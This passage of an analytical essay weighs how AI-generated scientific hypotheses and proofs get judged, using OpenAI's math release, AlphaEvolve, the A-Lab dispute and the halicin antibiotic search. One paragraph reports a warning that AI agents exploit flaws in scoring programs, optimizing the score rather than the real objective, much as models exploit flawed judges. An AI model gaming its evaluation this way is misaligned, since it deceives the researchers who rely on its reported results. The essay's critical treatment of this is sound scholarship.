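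Reports differ on who found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that an internal audit found the problems. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody had checked all the others.

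Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Other readers struggled to judge the papers at all. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper about one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, and its response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination".

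An unreadable proof can still be correct, so a judge who discards it may lose a good result. The colleague was an expert on the problem, so he probably needed a better explanation of this proof rather than more general knowledge.

OpenAI had given more human attention to a smaller release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In it, OpenAI staff said that they had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and that they took responsibility for their correctness. Taking responsibility was much easier for ten proofs than for the hundreds in the larger release. In October, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about 50% of the larger release's results without full verification.

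OpenAI brought in outside experts for three further results, announced on October 26. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. It comes with a Lean proof, and the experts examining it include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they stressed that their participation doesn't certify the result. Another result, in mathematical physics, has a 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

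The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI has consulted, advises companies not to choose in advance who sees results first. It argues that choosing gives mathematicians unequal access and lends the company the reputations of those it picks. The practice also biases the selection of experts who judge the results, because a company could choose people who are likely to be favorable.

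Much of the October release has not yet been independently confirmed. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the 372 families, lists independently compiling and checking their Lean proofs as future work. At the end of November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

### Programs that a computer can run

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, searches for computer programs. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives it as an example of a system that ranks its candidates by task-specific tests. A person first writes a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then prompts language models to improve some of its earlier programs. It runs and scores each new version and uses the better ones in the next round.

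One task was to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers using as few multiplications as possible. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for tables of complex numbers. Finding it took a long search, but a computer can confirm it quickly by expanding the algebra and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the correct values. Testing each candidate takes so little computation that nobody has to rank them by intuition.

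Other scores are only estimates. Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to machines in its data centers, and scored each version in a simulator based on past workloads. A version that scored well could still do badly on future jobs. Google then put the winning version into use and reported that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which is better evidence of its performance than the simulator's score.

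With a system like this, a person makes the difficult judgment at the start, when deciding what to score. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well without meeting the real objective. Over thousands of rounds of improvement, the system would probably exploit any fault in a chemist's scoring program, such as overrating large molecules, just as a model trained to please a judge can exploit the judge's faults.

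### Experiments that somebody has to interpret

Szymanski and colleagues described a robot laboratory called the A-Lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). They chose target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and took X-ray measurements. Other software identified the product. If too little of the target had formed, the system changed the recipe and tried again. The team reported that the laboratory made 41 of 58 targets (71%) in 17 days.

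The disputed step was identifying the products. X-rays bounce off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks. A powder often contains several compounds whose peaks overlap, so the software looks for a mixture that would produce the whole pattern. If two structures produce nearly the same peaks, a good fit doesn't show which one is in the powder.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues reanalyzed the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable and objected that the predicted structures gave each element its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. Gerbrand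 Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

Both sides have a point, but they are counting different things. The robots did carry out the experiments, and making a known material on demand is useful. However, it is possible that none of the 41 materials was new. The critics could raise this problem without repeating the syntheses because they were questioning how the team had evaluated its tests.

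A chemist whose compound appears to bind to a protein has to judge whether it really bound or an impurity caused the signal. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that attempts to make a material can take months and that the result still needs interpreting before it counts as evidence. They add that experienced researchers know which recipes tend to leave impurities and which measurements mislead, but rarely write this down. That knowledge helps researchers choose what to test and interpret the result.

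### A drug search that also tested its low-ranked candidates

Some biological tests are easier to interpret. The search that identified the antibiotic halicin measured whether bacteria grew. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues trained a model on molecules that did or didn't stop *E. coli* from growing, then had it rank existing drugs and experimental compounds. In the laboratory, 51 of 99 highly ranked molecules stopped the growth (52%), compared with 2 of 63 from the bottom of the ranking (3%).

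Unlike most studies of this kind, this one tested candidates expected to fail, so it gives two parts of a discovery curve, with a steep drop from 52% to 3%. Other people had designed all the molecules the model judged. Its success is evidence that a judge who has seen the results of enough similar tests doesn't need design knowledge. It doesn't show how well the molecules' designers would have ranked them.

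The success rate also depends on which test is used. The 52% covers only the first test, whether a molecule stops bacteria in a dish. A molecule that passes may still be toxic or may never reach an infection in a patient. According to Tomašev and colleagues, turning a proposed molecule into a proven drug can take a decade, and one estimate is that a new drug costs $2.6 billion.

More recent systems propose treatments as well as rank them. Robin, for example, proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages the retina. Bisht and colleagues note that people still chose the problem, provided the data and defined success. One promising candidate is also not enough to calculate a success rate, because a system could propose it on the first try or after fifty failures.

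### When people's opinion decides

Some systems write whole research papers, and reviewers usually judge them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes one system that writes papers for about $15 each and another, FARS, that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. In Leike's example of conference reviewing, four people each spend three hours on a paper. At that rate, even if their verdicts were excellent, reviewers would need 1,200 hours in total to judge the 100 papers, more than five times as long as FARS took to write them.

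Using a language model to judge hypotheses saves time but may not give reliable answers. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that the developers of ChemCrow, an AI system with access to chemistry tools, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Newer models may do better, but reviewers would need evidence of that before relying on one.

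Judging whether a result is new depends on people, even when a computer can check everything else. In 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing such problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. The solutions were useful and presumably correct, but checking the proofs could not have shown that they had already been published.

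A dispute in September 2026 concerned how much an AI system had contributed to a discovery. Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, because "helped" could mean supplying the central idea or drawing a conclusion from results the group already had. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work as claimed, but not what Claude knew beforehand. To establish that, an outside judge would need a dated record of what the researchers gave Claude and what it wrote in reply.

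The origin of the Navier–Stokes proof is similarly disputed. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The Lean proof cannot settle the dispute, because a proof is equally valid whoever thought of it first.

### What systems release besides their code

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding and colleagues audited what 24 working research systems make available to outsiders. Of these systems, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces (logs of what the program did) needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% report any method for checking that their results are new.

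The first two figures are probably more reliable. When a second person coded the same systems, the two coders agreed more often about released files than about novelty checks. The sample isn't random, since Ding and colleagues screened 125 publications and concentrated on AI research done on computers. That focus should make the low figure for traces more worrying, because such systems can save a log much more easily than a chemist can record bench work.

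Nine of the systems could run a full cycle of research and feed the results back into their next step. In seven, the only feedback came from rerunning things mechanically. An eighth relied on its developers' claim that it had checked its results. Only the ninth had an outside check within the cycle, and its developers built it before research agents used language models.

A judge can learn from the code how a system searches in general, but not what happened in the run that produced a particular hypothesis. She can reproduce the program's random choices by rerunning it with the same seed, but if she doesn't have the seed, she might have to try a huge number of possibilities, as with the designer who used 40 random bits. The seed helps only if she also has the same model and data, so it would be of little use with the unreleased model behind OpenAI's manuscripts.

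A trace of a discovery program's run can show a reviewer much of what the finished hypothesis leaves out about its design, such as how many variants the program dropped and whether the chosen one scored well only after the program changed an assumption. It could also show which papers the program read, so the reviewer could check whether it missed a conflicting measurement.

A trace may not show a model's tacit knowledge or its real reasons for a choice. A very long log may not help a judge who has to search thousands of pages for the one doubtful step. The blueprints discussed earlier would organize this material, but somebody would still have to decide what to include.

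OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of its 372 families. Leech and colleagues object to calling these "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts of what the model tried. They say OpenAI also released the prompts it used for those ten, but International Business Times Australia cites a report that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts. A summary may leave out failed attempts that would help a reader see where a proof is fragile. This matters most for results without a Lean proof, since a complete formal proof is equally certain however many times the model failed before finding it.

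Chemistry offers some evidence that records of failed experiments, which chemists usually leave in their notebooks, can be useful to others. Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses, and Bisht and colleagues report that the model chose conditions for making a family of new compounds better than experienced chemists did. The model learned from many failures across many reactions, so the result doesn't establish how much the log of a single design would help.

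### Whether cheap hypotheses just lengthen the queue

Tomašev and colleagues argue that as hypotheses become almost free to produce, automated systems will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench" unless science changes how it allocates its resources. Computers can predict millions of crystal structures, but someone has to make and measure each one to confirm it. Some tests are also getting more expensive. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. AI can't create more volunteers for clinical trials, and if it helps design treatments for narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

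Better candidates reduce the number of tests needed per discovery. Tomašev and colleagues expect better ranking before costly tests to be highly valuable, and they recommend using simulations as filters. In the antibiotic study, the laboratory needed about two tests per success among the highly ranked molecules and about 32 among the low-ranked ones.

An invented example shows that both arguments can be right. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests a month and used to receive 100 hypotheses a month, of which 2% were good, so it made two discoveries a month. Now a program supplies 10,000 a month, and 2% are still good. If the laboratory picks at random, it still makes two discoveries, and 9,900 hypotheses go untested every month. If a judge raises the share of good hypotheses among those tested to 5%, the laboratory makes five discoveries, but the backlog grows just as quickly.

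The length of the queue is therefore a poor measure of whether the program helped. Untested hypotheses are easy to store, and most of them are bad. But each month's batch contains 200 good ones, and the laboratory finds only five. A perfect judge would fill all 100 tests with good hypotheses, so better judging could multiply discoveries by up to 20. After that, only more tests would help. Most laboratories have hit rates well below 100%, so they would make more discoveries with either better judgment or more tests.

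If a judge finds all of the program's hypotheses equally convincing, the laboratory gains nothing from having 10,000 of them instead of 100. Robots like the A-Lab's could run more tests, but the dispute over the A-Lab's products suggests that people would also have more results to interpret.

### Why published successes are a biased sample

The record of automated discovery consists mostly of results that someone thought worth announcing. OpenAI published 372 families from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell what distinguishes the model's failures from its successes, including whether it fails on particular kinds of problem.

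Leaving out the number of failures can also hide how much each success cost. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results, but Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If it spent $2,000 on each of 100 problems and solved ten, each solution cost $20,000, not $2,000.

The choice of problems can also be selective. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suggest that the model came up with them itself. OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this. A model that chooses its own problems has some of the advantage of a person who multiplies two primes and then asks others to factor the product. It can concentrate on questions it can answer. Those questions may still be interesting, but its success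 on them is a poor guide to how it would do on questions mathematicians bring to it.

When outsiders set the problems in advance, a system's failures can be counted as well as its successes. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge written by research mathematicians, and published the model's attempts. But OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review.

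A laboratory that tests only the candidates it selects also never learns which of the rejected ones were good. Stokes and colleagues know about the two active molecules at the bottom of their model's ranking only because they tested low-ranked molecules too.
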